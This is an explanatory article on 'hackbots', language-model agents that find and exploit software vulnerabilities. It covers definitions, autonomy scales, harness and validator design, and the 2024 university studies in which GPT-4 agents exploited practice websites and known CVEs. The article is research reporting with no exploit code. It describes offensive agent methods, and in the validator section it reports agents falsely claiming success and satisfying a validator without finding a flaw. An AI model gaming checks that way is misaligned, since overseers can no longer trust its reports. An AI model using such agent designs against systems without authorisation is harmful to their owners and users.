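# Hackbots: AI systems that find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, and how far they had come by 2024

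## What is a hackbot?

A hackbot is an automated system in which AI does a meaningful part of the work of finding software vulnerabilities and, usually, exploiting them. The AI is nearly always a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Ordinary code around the model sends web requests, runs security tools, keeps notes and sets limits. A company can use a hackbot to test its own product before release. An independent researcher can use one to earn rewards from companies that pay for reports of flaws, and a criminal or a hostile state can use one to break in.

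The word "hackbot" is only a few years old, and people use it for different things. Some mean a program that works through a website unattended, while others include an assistant that saves a human tester some typing. What hackbots could do in 2024 therefore depends a good deal on the definition. The disagreement over the word is hard to understand without the older, more settled vocabulary of computer security.

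### Vulnerabilities and the people who look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. Suppose a phone company's customer logs in and opens a bill, and the page's web address ends in the bill's number. The customer mistypes the number and gets a stranger's bill, because the site checked that the visitor had logged in but not that the bill was theirs. Flaws of this kind are common and sometimes very damaging. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a July 2023 warning from the Australian and US government agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA, lists a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The agencies explain that developers cannot fix these flaws with one standard piece of code because each case is different.

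To exploit a vulnerability is to make use of it, and "an exploit" is also a working demonstration that this can be done. In the phone company example, the exploit is just the altered address and the wrong bill on the screen. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate achievements. A tester who notices the number in the address only suspects a flaw until the second bill confirms it. A reported vulnerability that turns out not to exist is a false positive. HackerOne is a company that collects vulnerability reports for other organisations. Under its *Code of Conduct*, a report without a demonstration counts as "Not Applicable", and testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to show the harm.

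Public flaws usually get an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that began in 1999. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each vulnerability has one record, with a number such as CVE-2014-12345. The year is that of assignment or publication, not discovery. Software makers, researchers and other partner organisations assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to name at least one affected product and, if known, the type or cause of the flaw.

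The content of a catalogue entry makes a large difference to any test of an AI system. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but not yet fixed on the system under attack, so an attacker can start from the hints in its catalogue entry. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to those who run or maintain the system. It has no entry, so the attacker has to work out where to look and what to look for.

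The catalogue is also an incomplete measure of success. The CVE Program does not assign numbers to flaws built in deliberately for teaching or research, so a system earns no CVE for solving a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player retrieves a hidden string from a vulnerable machine. The program also doesn't number flaws that nobody intends to publish, and HackerOne allows a finder to publish only with the approval of the organisation concerned. A hackbot might therefore find a hundred real flaws in private companies' websites without earning any CVEs.

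Organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems in several ways. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. According to one definition in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) accepts reports but does not pay for them. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* describes this as a structured route for reports, with guidelines that also help protect the finder from legal action.

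Whoever receives a report then judges whether it is real, new and important. This is called triage, and many reports fail it. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) lists the usual reasons for closing a report: it duplicates an earlier one, is spam, is merely informative, or does not apply. So the number of reports a hackbot has submitted is much weaker evidence than the number that passed triage.

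Testers have long used automation. A scanner is a conventional program that checks a system against a fixed list of known problems. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes or odd behaviour. Both could easily miss the phone bill flaw, because the page with the stranger's bill loads normally and nothing crashes, even though this visitor should not be able to read it. ACSC, CISA and NSA warn that not all scanning tools can detect such flaws, and that those that can may need special configuration and custom rules.

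A language-model agent instead works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches (2025) contrasts a scanner that crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known signature with an agent that picks promising parts of an application, writes its own test and interprets the outcome. Such an agent could in principle read the name on the bill and recognise that it belongs to someone else, but experiments are needed to show how often agents managed this in practice.

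### From a conference title to a definition

The word "hackbot" appears to come from the title of a talk, "How NOT to Train Your Hack Bot", given at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to GBHackers' *Black Hat USA 2023*, Ariel Herbert-Voss, founder of the start-up RunSybil, spoke on the dos and don'ts of building "offensive GPTs", or language models for attack. The programme of the AI Village, part of the DEF CON hacker convention, lists the same talk with Shane Caldwell as second speaker. The abstract in Black Hat's *How NOT to Train Your Hack Bot* (2023) describes a planned demonstration of how people can and cannot use models like GPT-4 to find vulnerabilities in applications, but does not define "hack bot".

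Security researcher Joseph Thacker defined the term in *All About Hackbots* in February 2024. Thacker had "settled on" the word after seeing it in a 2023 Black Hat talk. The essay doesn't name the talk, but it was almost certainly Herbert-Voss's, which has the word in its title. Thacker wrote just after the release of a research paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, and welcomed it, despite its flaws, as official support for a claim Thacker had been making for a year that existing models could already hack on their own with the right set-up.

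Thacker defines a hackbot as any automated system that uses AI "in a meaningful way" to find vulnerabilities in "hardened production applications". Production applications are the live ones that real customers use. "Hardened" means that people have already worked to secure them, and Thacker's example is an application with a bug bounty, where outsiders have been searching for flaws for money. Requiring a hardened target makes the definition demanding, because a live application with a bounty usually no longer has the textbook flaws that a system could find on a deliberately broken practice site.

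"Meaningful" is vaguer, and Thacker set no threshold for it. He lists jobs that AI could do inside such a system: choosing a tool and its settings, guiding the system towards particular features, deciding which parts of a request to test and with what, judging whether an attempt worked, and writing the report. Some of these jobs matter much more than others. An ordinary scanner that used a language model only to write up its results would have AI doing one of them, but few people would call it a hackbot.

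Thacker states much more firmly that a hackbot is more than a model. He describes most hackbots of the time as combinations of AI with traditional code, existing tools and fuzzers, and writes that "LLMs by themselves can't hack anything." Credit for a result therefore belongs to the whole system, and the same model can do well in one system and badly in another.

Thacker knew of four companies building hackbots, each with a different approach, and expected two or three times as many within six months. The attraction was partly commercial, since a hackbot that reliably earned bounties would be "a free-money machine" until it ran out of flaws to find. Thacker also thought that thousands of copies working at once might find a very large share of the vulnerabilities on the internet, which would be good or bad depending on who ran them.

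### What each definition covers

Thacker's later article for HackerOne's site, *The Rise of Autonomous Hackbots in Cybersecurity*, defines a hackbot differently, as an AI-driven tool "designed to autonomously identify and exploit vulnerabilities". This definition drops the hardened production application and adds two requirements: the tool must work autonomously, and it must exploit what it finds. Andrew Pratt's *Machine vs. Machine*, on the same site, similarly describes AI agents that identify and exploit systems with little or no human guidance.

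HackerOne's own definition was broader. In February 2025, its co-founder Michiel Prins applied the word to both "AI-powered assistants and agents" in *Welcome, Hackbots*. The difference is partly explained by purpose, since Thacker was describing a new kind of machine, while Prins was announcing rules of conduct for a platform. A broad definition helps such rules hold every user of AI responsible for the results.

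Three cases show where the definitions differ: a conventional scanner, a chatbot that a human tester consults, and an agent given only a web address.

| Definition | Scanner | Chatbot that helps a tester | Agent with only a web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thacker, February 2024 | No, it uses no AI | Doubtful, since the person does the hunting | Yes, if its purpose is to test hardened live applications |
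| Thacker, for HackerOne | No, it cannot adapt | No, it does not act autonomously | Yes, if it also exploits what it finds |
| Prins, for HackerOne, February 2025 | No, it uses no AI | Yes, as an assistant | Yes |

The disagreement over chatbots has practical effects, as Shift shows. Shift is an add-on that puts a language model inside Caido, a program testers use to inspect web traffic. Its creator, Justin Gardner, wanted it to take over repetitive work, such as reformatting a request, and leave the tester the parts that need "a hacker's brain". Prins quotes Gardner among the "Hackbot operators", next to XBOW, a company that was building an AI penetration tester. Thacker's later article mentions Shift as one of the paid applications that make human testing faster, separately from "full blown hackbots". If a statistic about hackbots includes tools like Shift, it mostly describes people using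 better software.

The agent with a web address may not count as a hackbot under a strict reading of the 2024 definition, which specifies "hardened production applications". University researchers have good reasons, including legal ones, to test on copies and practice sites, and an agent built only to attack those would be excluded, however independently it works. Thacker, who cited an academic paper as evidence that hackbots were possible, clearly did not intend this. A program that uses a model to help read source code and flags likely errors without proving them could satisfy the 2024 definition, but it fails the later one, which also requires exploitation.

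The most useful definition for judging the work of 2023 and 2024 keeps two of Thacker's original conditions, that the system is automated and that AI does a meaningful share of the work. It treats the target's difficulty as something to record with each result rather than as a condition. This definition includes the university agents and the start-ups' products, but excludes scanners and testers who ask a chatbot for advice. Autonomy is also better recorded with each result, because it is usually a matter of degree.

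### Where people take part

In October 2025 HackerOne (2025) announced that "fully autonomous Hackbots" had emerged, and credited autonomous agents with more than 560 valid reports. The rules that Prins had published that February forbade hackbots to operate "in a fully autonomous manner". Both statements can stand, because they concern different parts of the job. A person may take part at any of five stages:

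- Choosing the target. Somebody decides which site or program the system may test and where the limits lie. On a bounty platform, the published policy of each programme sets the limits.
- Supplying a login. Much of an application lies behind a sign-in page, and the flaw in the phone company's site is invisible to anyone without an account. ACSC, CISA and NSA advise testing with several accounts at different levels of privilege. Somebody has to create them.
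- Steering. During the run a person may suggest where to look, answer the system's questions, carry out a step it cannot manage, or stop it when it goes astray.
- Checking. Somebody confirms that a claimed vulnerability is real. Some systems have a validator, an automatic check that does part of this work before anyone reports the flaw.
- Reporting. Somebody sends the finding to the organisation concerned, answers the questions that come back, and takes responsibility for it.

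A hackbot works "without user input" when nobody steers it between the start of a run and the point where it presents a finding. Someone may still choose the site and enter a password beforehand, and someone else may read the finding before passing it on. The stronger phrase "without human involvement" applies only if people take no part in any of the five stages.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks this sort of distinction is too lenient on vendors and proposes six levels, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Level 0 is work without any tools, which hardly exists. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and tools carry them out. At Level 2, a language model suggests steps and the person performs them. Level 3 systems run complete attack sequences in well-defined situations but need a person for unusual cases and for validation. Level 4 systems aim to cover the whole assessment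 with minimal intervention. Level 5 systems need no human involvement under any conditions. According to Mayoral-Vilches, no Level 5 system existed in mid-2025. In September 2026, *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* still placed current systems at Levels 3 and 4 because people had to review findings before submission.

The scale rests on the argument that anyone with a veto is a working part of the system, even if the veto comes hours after the run. The main example is XBOW, which advertised a tester that needed no human input, while its own security team reviewed the reports before submission. Validators do not change this conclusion for Mayoral-Vilches, who regards them as scripted tests that cannot settle a novel case. Mayoral-Vilches also takes into account the people who built the system, wrote its instructions and chose its tools.

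This is partly persuasive. If a company reports that nearly all its hackbot's submissions were valid, but people had removed the bad ones first, the accuracy is the result of both the hackbot's work and the reviewers'. But if an agent finds a flaw on its own and a person later confirms it, the agent still made the discovery. The point about builders applies to every program, so it matters mainly when the builders tuned the system to the same targets they then tested it on. Mayoral-Vilches also has a stake in the question as a researcher at Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, an open-source competitor to XBOW. However, the article calls CAI only "semi-autonomous".

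A single level also omits information that the five stages keep. An agent that finds a flaw unaided but isn't allowed to file the report, and an agent that files reports freely but needs human prompting every ten minutes, could both be rated Level 3, even though they would act very differently when aimed at a website.

### Why the evidence stops at the end of 2024

Hackbots existed by the end of 2024, but they had not yet changed the bug-hunting trade. Prins cites a survey of more than 2,000 researchers on HackerOne's platform in which 20 per cent considered AI essential to their work, up from 14 per cent in 2023. The platform had no special rules for hackbots until February 2025.

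Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, report that XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025 after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. In August, seven teams in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, together found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. By the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne was receiving more reports than ever before, 130 per cent up on a year earlier. Lee dates the start of the AI-driven surge to February 2026 and calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era". That cannot be literally true, since XBOW alone had filed 65 reports in the autumn of 2024, but it is believable that most reports still came from humans.

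A result from 2026 cannot show what a system could do in 2024, because both the models and the code around them had changed. Later work can still test the claims that people made at the time. Other researchers may have repeated an experiment and got a different answer, or found that a benchmark was easier than it looked. Later work can also check forecasts and supposed limits. Prins wrote in February 2025 that hackbots lacked the creativity and contextual understanding to exploit a vulnerability from end to end. Within five months, Prins reported in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW's first place had shown AI could be effective at finding certain types of vulnerability.

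The requirement for human review has lasted better. In February 2025, HackerOne's rule was that hackbots must not operate in a fully autonomous manner "yet". By late November 2026, it had removed the word "yet" but kept the rule.

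## How were the systems of 2023 and 2024 put together?

Most hackbots of 2023 and 2024 worked in a loop, as agents do. The model suggested what might be wrong with a target, ordinary software tested the idea, and the model used the target's reply to choose the next test. When an attack seemed to have worked, a person, a model or code checked whether it had. The ordinary code around the model is called the harness.

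One of the simplest published examples is Hero, a proof of concept that Thacker released with the February 2024 essay. Thacker offered it as inspiration, not as the best way to build a hackbot, but it has most of the parts that larger systems had.

### From a target to a finding

Hero starts from a recorded HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a website when someone opens a page or submits a form. On the phone company's site, this could be the request for one bill, including the bill's number and proof that the customer has logged in. Starting here is convenient because a person has already found an interesting page and logged in.

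Hero's model suggests vulnerabilities that the page might have and alters the request to test each one. For the phone bill, the test would be the same request with a different number. Ordinary code sends the altered requests and collects the replies, and the model judges whether any attempt worked. Hero's output lists the suggested vulnerabilities, the altered requests and the model's judgments.

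Other systems started with either less help or more. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, the paper that Thacker had welcomed, pointed their agent at a whole website without telling it what kind of flaw to look for. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, gave their system, Naptime, the target program's source code and a tool for navigating it. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about XBOW's system, reported that agents are better at finding vulnerabilities when they have the source code. An outsider testing a company's website usually doesn't have it, so success with source code is weak evidence of what a system could do without it.

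A fuller agent repeats the cycle many times. For one type of attack, Fang and colleagues' agent averaged 48 tool calls per success. Every reply adds to the text the model must process at the next step, and web pages are long. Most Naptime runs had a limit of 16 steps. The agent could end a run early by giving up or by claiming success, and a claim of success triggered an automatic check.

Glazunov and Brand also measured how much a harness adds, using a set of tests from Meta called CyberSecEval 2. In one group of tests, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for some data. When GPT-4 Turbo had to answer straight away, it scored 0.02 out of 1 with one try and 0.20 with twenty. Inside Naptime, it scored 0.71 with one try and 1.00 with twenty, so extra tries explain only a small part of the improvement. The tools don't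 account for all of the rest, because Meta's version also barred the model from writing out its reasoning.

The harness made less difference on a harder group of memory flaws. When both set-ups used the same crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.36 on a single try, but from 0.42 to 0.76 over twenty tries.

These results broadly support Thacker's claim that models cannot hack anything by themselves. Thacker's later work also suggests that Hero was far from a finished product. According to PentesterLab (2026), Thacker and a colleague spent five months building a later hackbot, which reportedly found 126 vulnerabilities.

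### Fuzzing

Automatic hacking is older than language models. In August 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which computers attacked and defended software with no human help. Brumley (2018) recalls that more than 100 US entrants registered and DARPA cut them to seven. The finalists competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh team. DARPA (2016) described it as the first machine invited to DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament.

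Rapid7's *Why the Robot Hackers Aren't Here (Yet)* explains that the automated bug-finding in that contest combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for values that would lead the program to a particular point in its code. The article dates from the time of GPT-3 and was pessimistic about what machine learning could add. It argued that AI was good at some tasks, but that finding bugs might not be one of them yet.

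Fuzzing was already very productive. A fuzzer can run unattended for days and requires little knowledge of the program under test. Rapid7 notes that many people find zero-days while they are still learning to use one. When a fuzzer causes a crash, it keeps the input responsible, so anyone can reproduce the crash. Glazunov and Brand think this is a significant reason fuzzing has spread much more widely than static analysis, which examines code without running it and produces warnings that someone then has to confirm.

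But a crash shows only that the program handled one input badly. Before it can become an exploit, someone has to find out why it happened, whether an attacker could cause the same fault in normal use, and whether the attacker would gain anything beyond stopping the program. *A systematic review of fuzzing based on machine learning techniques* (2019) reports that only a few of the many crashes turn out to be vulnerabilities.

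Some tools use rules of thumb to judge whether a crash is exploitable. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes one from Microsoft that rates a crash as exploitable if the program tried to execute an illegal instruction, since an attacker may have diverted the program. It rates a division by zero as unlikely to be exploitable. Rapid7 warns that turning even a crash rated exploitable into a reliable exploit takes a lot more work.

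*When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* (2024) lists three uses for language models in fuzzing, which are writing drivers, generating inputs and detecting bugs. A driver is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the part of the software under test. Generating inputs is hard when the target accepts only text that follows strict rules. A compiler, for example, rejects most randomly altered programs at once, so those programs don't test the code behind that first check. In *Fuzz4All* (2023), a model wrote and varied the inputs. Across nine real systems, including the compilers GCC and Go, these inputs exercised significantly more of the code than those from the leading fuzzers.

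*When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* warns that the inputs models generate are often invalid or too similar to each other. At the end of 2025, *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* still found that drivers written by models produced false positives, where the mistake is in the driver and the software may be fine. This happened partly because the models were wrong about how the software's functions were supposed to work.

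Fuzzing is also poor at finding variants, which are new flaws that resemble ones the developers have already fixed. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison quotes Google's researchers saying this, and he considers language models well suited to finding variants. This is plausible, because a model can read the earlier fix to see what kind of mistake to look for.

Web testers use "fuzzing" in a slightly different sense, to mean sending a site many guesses at the names of hidden pages and files. Thacker's *ffufai*, published under the GitHub username jthack, adds a model to a conventional fuzzer of this kind. The model suggests which file types to try, based on the web address and the site's reply, and the fuzzer does everything else.

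### Scanners, browsers and terminals

A hackbot's other tools were mostly ordinary programs that testers already used. Fang and colleagues gave their agent a browser that it controlled through code, a terminal for running other programs, and a Python interpreter. Naptime also had Python, because models make arithmetic mistakes that a one-line script avoids. Its debugger let the agent pause the target program and inspect its memory.

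Scripted tools are fast and do the same thing every time, but they can only handle situations that their developers anticipated. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) ran two well-known open-source tools, ZAP and Metasploit, against the same 14 web vulnerabilities they used to test their agents, and neither tool exploited any of them. The comparison is a little unfair because Metasploit is largely a library of ready-made exploits for known flaws, and the researchers deliberately chose recent ones.

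Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, wrote its own probes for web applications, although thousands of ready-made scanning templates would have covered more ground, faster and more reliably. An experienced tester would normally run the standard tools first and then improvise.

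### What the model decides

Thacker's list of jobs for AI begins with choosing a tool, its settings and its wordlist, the list of names or passwords the tool will try. Models could do this, but not consistently. Wang and colleagues saw Claude Code check every network port on a machine in one session, the 1,000 most common in another, and its own selection of ports in a third. They were testing a 2025 model, so the models of 2023 and 2024 were probably no more consistent.

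The system then has to decide which features to attack and which parts of a request to alter. Human testers rely on small clues for this. Wang and colleagues describe a pattern in page addresses that models often failed to recognise, though it would immediately suggest to an experienced tester which software runs the site. The agents of 2024 also had trouble changing strategy. Fang and colleagues describe runs in which the agent kept trying a strategy that could not work, and one kind of attack that it never tried after starting with another.

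Judging whether an attack had worked caused a lot of trouble. Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that tried to read a password file on the target server. Because of a mistake with quotation marks, it read the one on its own machine instead and took this for a success. A model that writes a report on such a run can make the false positive more convincing, because the report will be fluent and include real output.

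A model can also refuse hacking requests. Thacker complained in February 2024 that GPT-4 was already refusing a fair number of them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 refused 31 per cent of the time and exploited no vulnerabilities.

### Did hackbots look at the screen?

Thacker's later article for HackerOne's site lists three building blocks of a hackbot: language models, integration with tools, and computer use. Computer use means operating a computer, or at least a browser, as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Thacker considers it essential for human-like hacking, because a hackbot cannot otherwise understand all the features of a modern application. Any hackbot that had this ability in 2024 could fairly be called multimodal, because it worked with images as well as text.

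The leading experiments of 2024 worked from the text and code of web pages instead. Fang and colleagues' agent controlled a browser with no visible window, and they state that it did not use the visual features of websites. Zhu and colleagues went further and removed images and styling from each page before the agent received it, because page code made up most of the text they were paying the model to process.

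Computer use became publicly available only on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public test version and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first leading model to offer one. The model takes screenshots as input and calculates how far to move the cursor. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and the model had difficulty with scrolling, dragging and zooming. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9 per cent using only screenshots, compared with 7.8 per cent for the next-best system.

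That left about ten weeks of 2024 in which a hackbot could have used it. A start-up may have tried this privately, but there is little sign of it in published work. Thacker's article mentions "vibe coding", a phrase from 2025, so the article describes later products. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues reviewed the field and knew of no penetration-testing system that had applied computer use or made effective use of images.

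They had missed at least one attempt. Two months earlier, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *HackWorld*, had tested screen-operating agents on 36 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one of the 36 from screenshots alone, and two when it also received a text description of the screen. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four. Ren and colleagues concluded that poor reasoning and planning held the agents back more than trouble perceiving the screen, since different ways of presenting the screen made no significant difference. But with so few successes, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. The tasks were also competition exercises, so the results do not show whether Thacker is right about large commercial applications.

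XBOW did use screenshots in its 2025 bug-bounty work, but to avoid attacking the same application twice. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, software compared the screenshots to find near-identical websites. "Multimodal" therefore describes what hackbot builders were aiming for better than it describes the published systems of 2024.

### One agent or a team

The early agents worked alone. In the summer of 2023, *End to end hacking with language models* connected GPT-4 to a Linux machine through a terminal and set it to work on practice targets. Fang and colleagues' agent also did everything itself, from exploring the site to carrying out the attack.

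Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that earlier agent, thought this was too much for one model. The record of a run grows quickly, and a single agent that has spent a long time on one kind of attack has difficulty going back to try another. They divided the work into three layers. A planner explores the site and decides which kinds of attack to try and where. A manager picks a specialist for each job and passes on information from earlier runs. Four of the six specialists handled particular types of flaw, one operated a scanner, and one was a generalist.

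One of their logs shows how this could help. The manager sent the same specialist to a website three times. On the first run, it logged in and then stopped after listing suggestions. On the second, it found a real flaw, but not the one from the CVE catalogue that the researchers were looking for. On the third, it explored more of the site's menus and exploited the right flaw.

The team of agents had a single-try success rate 4.3 times that of a lone GPT-4 agent. When the researchers removed the planning layer and called the specialists at random, the rate fell to a thirteenth. The test was small, with 14 vulnerabilities and five tries at each, so this was a drop from roughly thirteen successful runs to one. Replacing the specialists with a single generalist cut the rate by about half, and so did taking away the specialists' reading material. Much of the benefit of specialisation may therefore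 have come from giving each agent the right documents.

Glazunov and Brand dealt with the same weakness more simply. They had hoped to cover several hypotheses in each Naptime run, but this proved very inefficient. Instead, they started many separate runs and used the automatic check to pick out any that succeeded.

Later models made the elaborate designs look less necessary for a while. Wang and colleagues tested several systems on 120 vulnerable set-ups, and Claude Code, with no special preparation, did better than all the purpose-built ones. When the researchers changed either its model or its harness, the agent never got as far as confirming a specific weakness. They then added a conventional planning program to keep track of what the agent had learned and which actions were possible, and success rates rose by more than 20 per cent.

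Commercial systems have also kept the division of labour. In 2026, XBOW described a coordinator that directs thousands of agents, and Cloudflare assigned one "hunter" agent to each class of attack.

### How a system checks its own findings

Hero leaves the final judgement of success to the model. Zhu and colleagues read the logs and confirmed each success by hand, which is reliable but slow. In a capture-the-flag exercise, checking is easy because the agent succeeds only if it obtains a hidden string. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) calls this a "crisp success criterion". Naptime's equivalent was a crash, which its harness could confirm automatically.

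Live websites have no hidden strings, and asking a second model whether a finding is real is a poor substitute because vulnerabilities are rare. Dolan-Gavitt explains the problem with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also gives a positive result for 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Similarly, most of the findings that even an accurate model confirms will be false positives.

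Repeated attempts make false reports more likely. When XBOW tested large numbers of published software packages, its agents attacked each one 100 times for each class of flaw. If a model wrongly accepted 1 per cent of failed attempts, and its mistakes were independent, a package with no flaws would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false report in 100 attempts.

Because a model can wrongly conclude that an attack worked, XBOW requires its agent to supply evidence that a validator, a piece of ordinary code, can test. For a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, the agent supplies a web address, and the validator opens it in a real browser to see whether the script runs. For many other flaws, XBOW hides a long random string somewhere that no attacker should be able to reach. The agent can't guess the string, so if it produces the string, it must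 have broken in.

This would work even for the phone company. A tester with two accounts could put a secret string in one customer's details and ask the agent, logged in as the other customer, to find it. But the tester has to set this up by hand, and Dolan-Gavitt lists flaws that expose one customer's data to another among those that are hard to validate automatically.

A validator's code can also be wrong. Dolan-Gavitt describes three occasions on which an agent satisfied a validator without finding a flaw. In one, the developers had forgotten to check what kind of address the agent submitted, and it submitted one that produced the expected message by itself. A strict validator also rejects some real vulnerabilities when the agent cannot supply the exact proof.

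A validator can also confirm a result that doesn't matter. Some home storage devices intentionally let users read any file, so finding a hidden string there doesn't prove a vulnerability. Glazunov and Brand found that some of Meta's tests contained an unintended, much easier way to crash the program. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty tries fell from 0.76 to 0.55, although all the earlier crashes had been real.

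XBOW never relied entirely on ordinary code to validate findings. *The Road to Top 1* says that a language model sometimes helped, and Dolan-Gavitt expected that models might one day check their own work well enough. In June 2026, XBOW (2026) still used fixed checks for most findings, but it compared complex flaws in an application's business rules with a description of likely threats that the system had generated. Cloudflare's 2026 system has models try to disprove each finding, and uses ordinary code only to check the format of the resulting file.

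## What did the university experiments show?

In 2024 a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released three studies of how well language-model agents could hack without human help. In the February study, agents attacked practice websites that the researchers had built. In the April study, they attacked real software, with and without a description of the flaw. In the June study, a team of agents attacked real software without a description.

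All three studies report two success rates. Pass at 5 is the share of flaws an agent exploits at least once in five tries, and pass at 1 is the average share it exploits in a single try. The researchers put more weight on pass at 5 because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Pass at 1 matters more to anyone who pays for each run or wants to avoid being noticed.

### February: practice websites

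For the February study, Fang and colleagues built websites containing 15 vulnerabilities. The sites had working databases and ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack cannot harm anyone else. The researchers rated four of the flaws easy, six medium and five hard. The easy flaws included a basic SQL injection, which lets a visitor send commands to a site's database through an ordinary form, and basic cross-site scripting (XSS), which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. One of the hard flaws required the agent to combine two kinds of attack to get into an administrator's account.

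The agent had ten minutes to reach a set goal, such as stealing private user information, and no hint about which flaw to look for. It had a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents on web hacking. Its detailed prompt encouraged it to be creative and to change strategy after a failure. OpenAI's software already handled much of the loop, so the researchers could build such an agent in as few as 85 lines of code.

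With GPT-4, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 42.7 per cent. GPT-3.5 exploited only one flaw (6.7 per cent), a SQL injection, in five attempts at each. Eight open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, exploited none, and many of them failed because they could not operate the tools. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, could use the tools and attempted the right kind of attack in 25.3 per cent of its runs, but it never succeeded in using the website's replies to complete one.

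GPT-4 succeeded much more often on some flaws than on others. It exploited two of the easy flaws on all five tries, but four others on none. It exploited three flaws only once in five tries, including both of the hard flaws it managed. If every flaw had been equally hard, its single-try success rate of 42.7 per cent would have led it to exploit about 94 per cent of the flaws within five tries, rather than 11 of the 15. Fang and colleagues suspect that the two perfect scores reflect training data, since the attacks are common textbook examples.

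The researchers then ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Without the documents, or with a less detailed prompt, the agent exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. The documents mattered more than the prompt. With neither the documents nor the detailed prompt, pass at 5 fell to 13 per cent, or two flaws out of 15. The same model could therefore look nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on a few pages of documents and instructions.

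Fang and colleagues also tried the agent on about 50 real websites. They looked for old sites that nobody seemed to be maintaining and excluded those unlikely to have flaws, such as sites with only fixed pages. The agent found an XSS flaw on one site. The researchers saw no concrete harm because the site held no personal information. They could not find contact details for its creator.

One real site in 50 is a much less impressive result than 11 flaws in 15, but every practice site had a flaw, and nobody knows how many of the real sites did. The real-site trial was the only part of the three studies in which the researchers did not know beforehand that there was something to find, so it was the closest of their experiments to what a hackbot would have to do in practice. The result was modest even though the researchers had chosen sites they expected to be weak.

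Chris Rohlf, who had once done penetration tests on web applications, emphasized this trial in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). Rohlf also complained that readers could not tell how complex the practice sites were. In one example, the agent read source code to learn how a site handled its input. Rohlf took this as a sign that the agent could see the code behind the sites, which an outside attacker usually cannot see. The example does not make clear where the agent got the code.

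### April: known flaws in real software

The April study addressed the complaint about practice sites by using real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue. The other was ACIDRain, an attack that exploits how online shops and similar sites handle simultaneous database requests. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the flaws were in web applications, but others were in Python software and in a program for managing containers, the sealed packages many companies run their software in.

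This experiment again used a single agent and a short program (91 lines). The agent could read the CVE description of the flaw and search the web. With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87 per cent, and its success rate on a single attempt was 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 and the same eight open models exploited none. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so its success did not come simply from memorised answers.

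Some of the work was tedious. One successful attack on a WordPress site took 100 steps, 70 of them spent finding the way around the site. The agent failed to exploit two flaws. One was in Iris, a web application whose menus the agent could not operate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the researchers thought might have confused an agent with English instructions.

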